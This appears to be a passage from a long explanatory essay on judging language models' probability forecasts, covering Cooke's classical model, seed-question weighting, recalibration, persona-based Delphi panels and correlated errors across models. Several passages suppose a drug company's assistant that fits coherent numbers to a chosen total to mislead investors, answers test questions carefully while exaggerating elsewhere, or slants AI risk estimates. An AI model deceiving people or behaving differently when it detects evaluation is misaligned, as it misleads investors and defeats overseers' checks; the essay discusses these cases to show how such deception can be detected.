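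Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it can't reach immediately. But the settled answers were often worse. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when the researchers took the most frequent answer from a long sequence. With five earlier answers in the prompt, its accuracy was back to 78%. The settling may show only that a model tends to repeat its own earlier answers when many of them are in the prompt. Training the models to remove the drift made them more coherent, but it improved their calibration on some sets of questions and worsened it on others.

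A model's answers can stay consistent even when the belief behind them changes. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a guessing game in which a model secretly chooses something and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the model starts with an elephant, answers yes when asked whether it is large, grey and a mammal, and then drifts to a hippopotamus, its earlier answers still hold and the player can't detect the change from them.

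An analyst who wants to know whether the assistant's answers reflect a single credence should therefore ask for the parts and the whole in separate conversations, several times each, and do the arithmetic outside the model. An investor who only wants usable probabilities can then ask the assistant to reconcile its answers, as with the different framings, but the coherence of the reconciled answers is no longer evidence about the assistant's beliefs.

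### Coherent answers from a dishonest assistant

Coherence is also a poor test of honesty. A specialist who says 0.75 when asked outright and 0.60 with the betting wheel is incoherent, and nobody would call her a liar. Meanwhile, a drug company's assistant that wants investors to believe 0.85 can easily make the parts fit. It can say that the phase 2 effect was real with probability 0.95, that success is then 0.89 likely, and that success is 0.10 likely otherwise:

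0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.85

The chance of failure is 0.15, and every check comes out perfectly. But in a single conversation, the assistant could choose the total first and then choose parts to fit it.

Decomposition can still make such an assistant easier to catch, because it has to make more claims, some of which can be checked. A regulator can't look up the result of an unfinished trial, but can look up how often promising phase 2 effects turned out to be real for similar drugs. If the rate is about 70%, the assistant has to justify giving a higher figure for this drug.

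## Can a model's track record on known questions tell us how far to trust it?

A base rate lets the regulator check one of the assistant's claims. An analyst can also ask the assistant many questions with known answers and use the results to decide how much weight to give its forecast for the unfinished trial. Cooke's classical model does this for human experts. Analysts have used it on nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning, and they have published the data, so anyone can test how well it works.

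### Scoring an expert on seed questions

Seed questions in the classical model are about quantities, such as the percentage of patients who dropped out of a past trial. The expert answers with three values, her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks the true figure has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values create four ranges with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If she is well calibrated, the true figures for 20 seed questions should fall in the four ranges about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

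Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing the actual counts with these:

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

Here N is the number of seeds, s_k is the share of true figures that fell in range k, and p_k is the probability of that range. T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst looks it up in the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

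| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 16.44 | 0.0009 |

For expert A, T is 2 × (8 ln(8/9) + 2 ln 2) = 0.89, which could easily happen by chance. The true value fell outside expert B's outer values on 9 of the 20 seeds, whereas a calibrated expert would miss about two.

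An expert could do well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the classical model also has an information score. For each seed it is

I = Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

where r_k is the share of the seed's scale that range k takes up. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest value among the panel's answers and the truth, with a tenth of that span added at each end. Suppose the scale for the dropout question runs from 5% to 65%. Expert A answers 25, 35 and 45, and expert B answers 32, 35 and 38. A's information score is 0.70 and B's is 1.76. The analyst averages these scores over all the seeds.

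An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, and is zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. If the dropout question is typical, the product is 0.58 for A and 0.0016 for B. B's narrow ranges don't make up for such bad calibration, so A gets about 360 times B's weight even without a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seeds, scoring the pool as if it were another expert.

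The analyst then pools the distributions with the same kind of weighted average that combined the three specialists' probabilities. For each possible value, the analyst takes the weighted average of the chances the experts give to the true figure being below it. Averaging the quantiles instead is easier but can give very bad results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. In a real study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true figure of 200.

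To use the method on the drug trial, the analyst would ask for a quantity, such as how many more patients per hundred will improve on the drug than on placebo. The chance of success is then the pooled probability that this difference is large enough to meet the endpoint.

### Does weighting beat a plain average?

Giving every expert the same weight takes less work, since it needs no seeds. Cooke and his co-authors compared equal weighting with performance weighting on 49 studies from after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seeds. They set the performance weights using 80% of a study's seeds, scored both pools on the rest, and repeated this for different splits of the seeds. Performance weighting had the better combined score, calibration times information, in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would have about a 2 in 10 million chance of occurring.

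The gain came from narrower distributions. On the seeds held back for testing, the performance-weighted pools had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for the equally weighted ones. For single best guesses, weighting mattered less than pooling the experts' distributions instead of averaging their medians. A plain average of the medians typically had errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted pool's and 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted pool's. The ratio of those two figures implies that equal weighting made the errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting did, and that comparison held no seeds back for testing.

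Some people are better than others at stating their uncertainty. Defenders of equal weights argue that differences between experts on a dozen questions may be luck, because someone was tired or the seeds happened not to suit them. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed among the experts, 1,000 times per study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could fully explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

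The weights in any one study can still depend heavily on which seeds are used. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. When the researchers left out three seeds at a time, eight of the experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of those eight the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method but not a particular set of weights.

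Calleo mentions another objection, that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule. An expert whose 90% ranges contain all 20 true figures, with ten above her medians and ten below, gets a calibration score of 0.24. If she knew the answers, she could deliberately set one range too high and another too low, and raise her score to 1. Few human experts know the answers to the seed questions, but a language model may have read them.

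On balance, human experts' records seem worth using when the seed questions are good. But O'Hagan's objection still applies, because the shuffling test also uses only seed questions and can't show that the differences between experts persist on the questions people need answered.

### Weighting language models

An analyst can ask a model about hundreds of past trials in an afternoon, but the classical calibration score penalizes small flaws too heavily when there are that many questions. If the true figures for expert A had fallen in the same proportions over 200 seeds instead of 20, her score would have been 0.03 instead of 0.83. A flaw too small to distinguish from luck on 20 seeds is obvious on 200, so any expert who isn't perfectly calibrated will fail if given enough seeds.

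Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, use a rule without this problem. They call it Cooke weighting, but it has no p-value, information score or cut-off. Each model gives a probability to every option in a multiple-choice question. The analyst takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, averages this over the N seeds in a subject, and turns the averages into weights:

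s_i = (1/N) Σ ln p_i(right answer)

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_m)

The last sum runs over all the models. Since exp(s_i) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that model i gave to the right answers, a model that typically gave them 0.80 gets twice the weight of one that typically gave them 0.40. This ratio is much smaller than the classical model's 360 to 1. Zheng and Zhang also tried multiplying the average scores by a constant before the second step, which makes the weights more unequal. Moderate constants helped, but large ones put too much weight on a few models.

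They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as the test, and repeated this for five random splits. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options per question. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each panel got right.

| How the panel combines answers | MMLU, three strong models | MMLU, seven mixed models | MMLU-Pro, three strong models | MMLU-Pro, seven mixed models |
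|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 93.86 | 92.10 | 86.02 | 83.81 |
| Majority vote | 94.19 | 92.27 | 86.99 | 84.22 |
| One weight per model | 94.17 | 93.27 | 86.86 | 86.99 |
| Separate weights for each subject | 94.04 | 94.27 | 88.03 | 87.78 |

Weighting hardly matters among three strong models on MMLU. The gap between 94.04% and 93.86% is smaller than the usual variation between splits, because the weights aren't far from a third each. On the test questions, the geometric mean probability of the right answer was 0.74 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.56 for GPT-5.4. Scores like these give weights of roughly 37%, 36% and 28%.

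In the mixed panel of seven, subject weights raised accuracy on MMLU from 92.10% to 94.27%. Much of this gain comes from offsetting the harm done by weaker members. On MMLU-Pro, equal averaging was less accurate with seven models than with three, and the weighted panel of seven still fell just short of Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, at 87.97%. But the panel made fewer confident mistakes, giving a wrong answer a probability above 0.70 on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude.

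Zheng and Zhang ran an experiment closer to the regulator's problem, adding five simulated experts to the three strong models. All five were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, the panel was right 67% of the time with equal weights, 85% with one weight per model, and 89% with separate weights for each subject. These results are another reason to score a drug company's assistant on the company's own past trials instead of on medicine in general.

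Separate subject weights need enough seeds to estimate them. With five seeds per subject on MMLU-Pro, the mixed panel did worse with subject weights (85.9%) than with one weight per model (86.5%). With fifty, it did better with subject weights (87.4% against 86.8%).

### How good is the current record?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 using a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Most were overconfident on a hard set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on easy questions about science and reading passages. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

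When researchers sort questions by how often models get them right, some of this pattern can appear by chance. Michael and colleagues therefore built a test whose difficulty they controlled. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables supply the correct probability for any guess. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by too little. Their average confidence went from 34.2% for guesses within one year to 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, while the correct average went from 9.6% to 92.0%.

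Models that reason before answering did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the correct probability, against 0.48 for the others, and their average calibration gap was about 4 percentage points instead of 15.

In Zheng and Zhang's study, somewhat newer models were still not well calibrated on hard exams, at least when they had to reply with numbers alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both had a calibration gap of about 0.14 on MMLU-Pro, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 26% of the questions and gave most of those wrong answers a probability above 0.70. Claude was right on 88%, so even complete certainty on every question would have made it overconfident by only 0.12. At least some of its gap must come from underconfidence. The size of the gap doesn't show that the two models need corrections in opposite directions.

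For forecasts of real events, the most useful record comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments for bots, programs that research questions and forecast them with language models. Its head-to-head score on a question that resolves yes is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

so a negative score means that professional forecasters gave more probability to what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 for a team of ten bots against ten professionals. In other words, the bots' probability for the actual outcome was typically about 0.3% lower, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20.03, or about 18% lower. Individually, the best professionals are still ahead, since four of the ten beat every bot.

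These tournaments also show that choosing forecasters by track record works on questions nobody could have memorised. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on about 200 questions, made a team of the best ten, and tested it on 99 other questions. Keeping the best ten and dropping the rest is the simplest form of performance weighting. Metaculus also tried other team sizes. The top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored about −2, but much larger teams did worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer tournament.

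The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* is a second comparison. It found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. This evidence is weaker because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate.

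These results don't show how far an investor can trust the assistant. The best bots search the news, combine several forecasts and often use more than one model. The questions range from elections to car deliveries. An assistant built on the same model could do much worse on drug trials.

### When a good record misleads

The answers to seed questions are often in a model's training data. After their life-expectancy test, Michael and colleagues used another model to check the replies for signs that the models had learned the life tables. They found strong evidence in 22% of all replies. The rate was 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for Claude Haiku 3. A model's score on answers it has memorized is weak evidence of how well it can predict the result of a trial still under way. As when testing a probe, the analyst should use trials that reported after the model's training data ends, and must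 also switch off web search or limit it to pages from before the result. Newer models are trained on more recent events, so each new model needs new seed questions.

Seed questions can be too easy even if no model has seen them. Claude Sonnet 4's average stated confidence was 83% on the reading questions, and it got 99% of them right. On the law school puzzles, its average was 71%, and it got 45% right. An analyst who used the reading questions as seeds would conclude that the model was underconfident by 16 points and raise its confidence on the puzzles to 87%, nearly twice its accuracy there. For the drug trial, the seeds should be as hard to predict as the trial itself, so they should not include drugs that everyone expected to work.

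The record also belongs to a particular version of a model, with its settings and prompt. A company can replace the model behind its assistant overnight, whereas a human expert changes little in a month. Smaller changes matter too. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 with the same prompt at two levels of reasoning effort. It scored 11.3 points for accuracy relative to other bots at the high level and 4.6 at the standard one. All eight models in that comparison scored higher with more reasoning. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models were much better calibrated when the prompt listed wrong answers alongside the right one. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), GPT-4o's rate of overconfident errors was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. An analyst should record the exact set-up and repeat at least some of the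 seeds whenever any of it changes.

Finally, seeds may not be independent. Suppose all 20 dropout questions concern trials from a year when an epidemic kept patients at home. Dropout would be higher than anyone expected in most of the trials, and a well-calibrated expert would be wrong repeatedly because of one surprise. When Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts with 100 strongly related seeds, the classical score rejected 68% of the experts at a threshold that should reject 5%.

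Calleo's simplest correction estimates how many independent seeds the real ones are worth, and shrinks T in proportion. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seeds were worth only 11 to 13. If expert A's and expert B's 20 seeds were worth 12, the scores would change like this:

| | T | Corrected T | Calibration score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
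| Expert B | 16.44 | 9.86 | 0.0009 | 0.02 |

B still looks badly calibrated, but A's weight is now about 18 times B's instead of 360 times. The estimate of dependence is uncertain because a surprise shared by the seed questions looks the same as a bias in the expert.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help, which matters for models because it's easy to ask them so many. Calleo shows that if the surprises in every pair of seeds have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. A thousand questions about one company's trials of one type of drug may therefore be no more informative than a few independent ones. Metaculus reduces the weight of some tournament questions whose outcomes are likely to be related. An analyst can do the same, or choose seeds from different diseases, companies and years. Different models' errors can also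 be correlated, which is a separate problem.

An assistant may answer even carefully chosen seed questions differently from other questions. If it can detect that a trial has already finished, it may answer carefully, but still exaggerate about trials that investors can bet on. We can avoid this by waiting for those trials to finish and then scoring the forecasts it gave investors beforehand.

### Recalibrating a single model

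An investor who consults only one assistant has no panel to weight, but can use seeds to correct the assistant's numbers. This is called recalibration. The investor collects the probabilities it gave to past trials, compares them with the results, and fits a curve that converts one into the other. A simple choice is a straight line in the log-odds L, the scale used earlier to average the answers to different framings:

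L(corrected) = a + b × L(stated)

If b is below 1, the correction pulls confident forecasts towards 0.50, which is the cure for overconfidence. A negative a lowers every forecast, to allow for optimism. Suppose the past trials give a = −0.2 and b = 0.7:

| Stated | Corrected |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |

The investor would then treat the assistant's 0.60 as 0.52. If trials that get a 0.60 succeed 52% of the time, this lowers the average Brier penalty on them by 0.08², or 0.0064. The improvement is small, but the correction takes almost no work once the records exist.

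Getting enough records is harder. If the investor looked only at trials that got a 0.60, they would need about 150 of them for a gap of 0.08 to reach two standard errors. Fitting one line to all the forecasts uses the data better, but assumes the errors follow that line. Either way, the investor should test the correction on later trials, because it will usually look better on the data used to fit it than on new data. When b is positive, recalibration also doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so, as with Cacioli's small models, it can't help an assistant tell promising trials from hopeless ones.

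As with a human specialist, the corrected number may be more accurate without being what the assistant believes. The assistant may actually have a credence of 0.60 in trials that succeed 52% of the time. It may instead have a credence of 0.52 and add 0.08 because training rewarded good news, in which case the correction happens to recover its belief. Or it may have no credence at all. The investor sees only the stated numbers and the results, which could be identical in all three cases.

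Someone checking the assistant's honesty can still learn something by fitting separate curves for its maker's drugs and for competitors' drugs. If trials the assistant gives a 0.60 chance of success succeed 60% of the time for competitors' drugs but only 52% for its maker's, the assistant is overstating the prospects of its maker's drugs. That would justify asking the company for an explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant was misreporting its credences, because a model that had read a lot of the company's publicity might believe it.

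## Can one model serve as a panel of experts?

An investor with only one assistant can have it forecast the drug trial as a cardiologist, as a statistician and as a former regulator, show each of them what the others wrote, and ask for revised figures, all within a few minutes. This kind of exercise often helps with human experts, but with a model its value depends mostly on whether the panelists' errors are partly independent.

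### Why panels help people

The best-known format is Delphi, a protocol of anonymous rounds that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give written reasons with their estimates, and the summary they see between rounds includes the main arguments, so a fact that only one expert knew can reach the others. But Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour.

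Averaging helps even without discussion, but how much it helps depends on how closely the errors are related. Suppose each of n estimates has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The errors' sum has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and ten estimates cut the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.8, ten estimates cut it only to 0.82σ², so they are worth 1/0.82 = 1.2 independent ones. In general, n estimates are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ:

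| Correlation between errors | Ten estimates are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

### Five personas and a mediator

Lorenz and Fritz used a single model as a Delphi panel. They had it answer questions about cybersecurity as five specialists: a defender of company networks, an engineer who takes malware apart, a researcher on AI security, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gave an estimate and a written rationale. The model also acted as mediator and summarised the estimates and the main arguments on each side, without saying which persona they came from. The personas then revised their estimates, and the researchers took the mean or median.

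The first test of the personas used quantities with known answers: the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The personas saw descriptions of the agents and all but one of their results, then estimated the missing result. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the measured rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other results.

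The models were using what they knew about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. Uninformed guessing produces a negative correlation in this test because the natural guess is the average of the remaining results, which is lower when the missing result is high. The models had not simply memorised the scores, either. When asked to recall one benchmark's results without seeing any others, they were off by 18.9 and 13.4 points.

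This is good evidence that a model can fill a gap in a table of similar cases, which is easier than most of what people ask experts to do. It isn't evidence for Delphi, because the benchmark test used a single round with no mediator. The personas' uncertainty was also less reliable than their estimates. Each persona gave a range of plausible values, but these ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

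### Comparison with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three published studies of human experts, this time with a mediator and a second round. In one, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with the help of increasingly capable AI. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the study's two human panels by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. But the two human panels differed by 16.6 points, so being close to one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

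The second study concerned ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The model panels stayed near the human medians on probabilities but not on open-ended counts. The experts estimated that the most capable AI would raise the number of criminal groups from 10 to 30, while GPT-5.1's panel estimated 27 and Opus 4.1's estimated 175. The third study concerned sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about half the experts' 120 millimetres, and the two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

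One large gap between the human and model estimates in the ransomware study came from the wording of a question. The worksheet gave two figures: victims pay in 30% of successful attacks, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was worded as the mean ransom across all successful attacks, but the intended quantity was the mean among those who pay. The human experts worked from $550,000, while four of the five personas in each model panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

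Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading what the models had written. GPT-5.1's rationales included the multiplication. Opus 4.1's left it out, but it appeared in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Once the researchers reworded the question, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. An analyst who had looked only at the original numbers might have taken them for low estimates of ransom size.

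Discussion had made the error worse. One Opus 4.1 persona had answered the question as intended, with an estimate of $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest, the persona cut its figure to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. The same persona on GPT-5.1 kept its figure and wrote that the others had probably mixed in the payment rate. The first-round reasons are therefore worth reading before a mediator summarises them, since a lone outlier may be the only estimate that answers the intended question.

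### What personas add

Changing the persona affects a model's estimates less than switching models does. In the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. Mediation reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points but left the gap between models at 4.4, as one would expect if each panel discusses only its own answers. In the malware study, Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", which changed the panel's estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

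A much larger test found no gain in accuracy. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 personas with a background in economics and had each answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The median persona forecast was about as accurate as the human panel's, but so were 100 runs with no persona. Average error with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, well within chance. The personas also barely disagreed. Their forecasts of the next year's inflation had a typical standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human forecasters.

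A narrow spread across personas can easily mislead. Suppose five personas give the drug trial probabilities of 0.57, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.63. The usual formula gives their average, 0.60, a standard error of 0.01. That would suggest a precise estimate if the answers came from five separate specialists, but they all come from one model, and the spread shows only how much its answer changes with the role.

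Personas can do more where the question is open to interpretation. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) had two sets of personas judge how similar stories were. The set with more distinct perspectives had less correlated errors (0.39 against 0.46). Its members were individually less accurate, but voting made up most of the difference, and the set got 75.3% right against the other's 76.0%. For the drug trial, the personas' reasons are more likely to be useful than their numbers. A persona told to think like a regulator may bring up a safety rule that the cardiologist left out, whether or not the persona has a credence of its own.

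### How far different models share errors

Asking different models gives more independent answers than asking one model repeatedly, but less independent than the number of companies selling models would suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that errors were correlated at 0.80 across repeated samples from one model and at 0.42 across different models of similar accuracy. Panels of three different models got about 2.7 percentage points more questions right than three samples from the best one.

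These correlations concern whether answers are right or wrong. If errors in probabilities were correlated in the same way, and a single forecast were typically off by 0.10, then the average of one forecast from each of three different models would typically be off by 0.078, less than the 0.090 for the average of thirty runs of one model.

Even nine different models don't amount to nine independent experts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of sentences. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the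 models' figure, and having them reason first lowered it to 1.9. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same ability.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each came from two different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models, which an investor would want to consult. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though for nearly every question at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

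Whole panels also fail together more often than correlations between pairs suggest. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Multiple-choice tests can hide this. In a set of 79 science questions, every model failed on the same ten when the answer options were not shown, but there was no question that they all failed when the options were shown.

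The only direct measurement for forecasts is harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that had already been resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so the outcome itself enters every model's error. Suppose two people write down probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.20, for events that happen half the time. Their errors would have a correlation of

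0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

although they share no information or mistakes. The 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models think alike, and the comparison with people is fair only if the human figures were calculated in the same way. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. Averaging them would leave most of that in place.

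### When a weaker model is worth adding

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a panel than a stronger one whose errors other members already make. Chen's results seem to conflict with this. Across all 455 panels of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less on easier ones.

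Both can be true, because it depends on how much weaker the newcomer is. Take a model whose forecasts are typically off by 0.10, and average it with one other:

| Second model's typical error | Correlation with the first | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.095 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.085 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.120 |

A slightly weaker model with different errors helps a panel more than an equally good near-copy, but a much weaker one does harm unless the analyst gives it less weight. The analyst can use seed questions to set the weights and to find out which model is best, which the investor wouldn't otherwise know.

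### Does discussion improve the estimates?

When the panelists are different models, discussion may help a little. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. For groups made up of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average log-score penalty fell from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. For three copies of one model, it rose from 0.525 to 0.545, which could be chance. The mixed groups' gain could also be chance, because it was the only significant result among four tests.

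Some of what looks like models learning from each other is just the effect of being asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o. Where the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each one to reconsider, in some runs without showing it any other answers. Copies that saw no other answers still changed their own 37% of the time. The majority vote over all the questions was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% after this private reconsideration. It was also right 77.35% of the time after the copies had read each other's answers and reasoning, which took 57% more text.

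The reason seems to be that copies follow the majority, whether it is right or wrong. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled what a copy's four peers said. The copy was right 14% of the time when one peer had the correct answer, 61% when two did and 89% when three did. A copy that alone has the right answer is therefore unlikely to persuade the others, which fits what happened to the Opus 4.1 persona with the ransom. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, so any improvement must come mainly from the vote.

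The amount of agreement in a transcript isn't much of a guide either. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion under different instructions. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground, but in 10% to 19% when told to stress-test each other's positions. Yet by the end, more than 90% of the answers were the same as at the start. The experiment shows that an analyst can produce consensus or conflict by changing the instructions, while the underlying answers hardly change. It can't show whether the models should have changed their answers, because the questions have no correct ones.

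Discussion makes most sense when panelists know different things. The survey of forecasting agents reports that giving each panelist its own share of the evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantive revisions. Schneider and Schramm also tried this and found about the same gain as with shared evidence, but the facts they handed out didn't improve the forecasts, so the panelists had little useful information to pool. For the drug trial, one panelist could read the phase 2 data, another the results of similar drugs, and a third the design of the new study.

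### The case for model panels, and the doubts

Model panels are quick and cheap enough to rerun whenever something changes, such as the available data. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 in eleven minutes for $11. When they repeated an ice-sheet study and added measurements made after the original, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

An analyst can also remove evidence from a model's briefing, whereas people can't forget what they have read. Suppose the drug company's assistant gives the trial a 0.85 chance of success. A regulator can run the panel again without the company's publicity in the briefing, and then without the phase 2 results. If only the first change lowers the forecast, the regulator learns that the forecast depended on the publicity. The test is imperfect because the model may have read the same publicity in training.

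*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports what 22 specialists at a workshop thought of using simulated experts to estimate AI risks. Some objected that the approach is new and lacks empirical support. Many also wanted it tested, because people who understand both AI and, say, biological weapons are scarce and expensive. The paper adds that the estimates reflect whatever was in the training data, and that officials may trust a human panel more even where the model forecasts better. It also raises the problem of circularity, since AI systems would be judging the dangers of systems like themselves, and a capable one might have reason to slant its answer.

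The benchmark results from Lorenz and Fritz partly answer the complaint about evidence, but only for questions that resemble the benchmarks. Their comparisons with human experts add little, because nobody knows whether the experts were right. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend more validation and combining simulated experts with human oversight, which seems sensible. The low price is a reason to run a panel more often, but it doesn't make the panel's members more independent.

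For the drug trial, the investor should consult three or four models with similar records on seed questions, run each several times to reduce random variation, and average the results. Personas are worth trying in the first round for the arguments they produce. If the models then discuss the trial, the investor should keep the original forecasts, because Lorenz and Fritz found that the first-round spread and the differences between models indicated uncertainty better than the final spread did.

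A problem much like circularity arises when the assistant belongs to the drug's maker. If training has biased it towards optimism about the company's products, its cardiologist, statistician and regulator personas will probably all share that bias. Five personas that agree on 0.85 are then hardly better evidence than one, and a real regulator would learn more from asking a single model that the company didn't help train.

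## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

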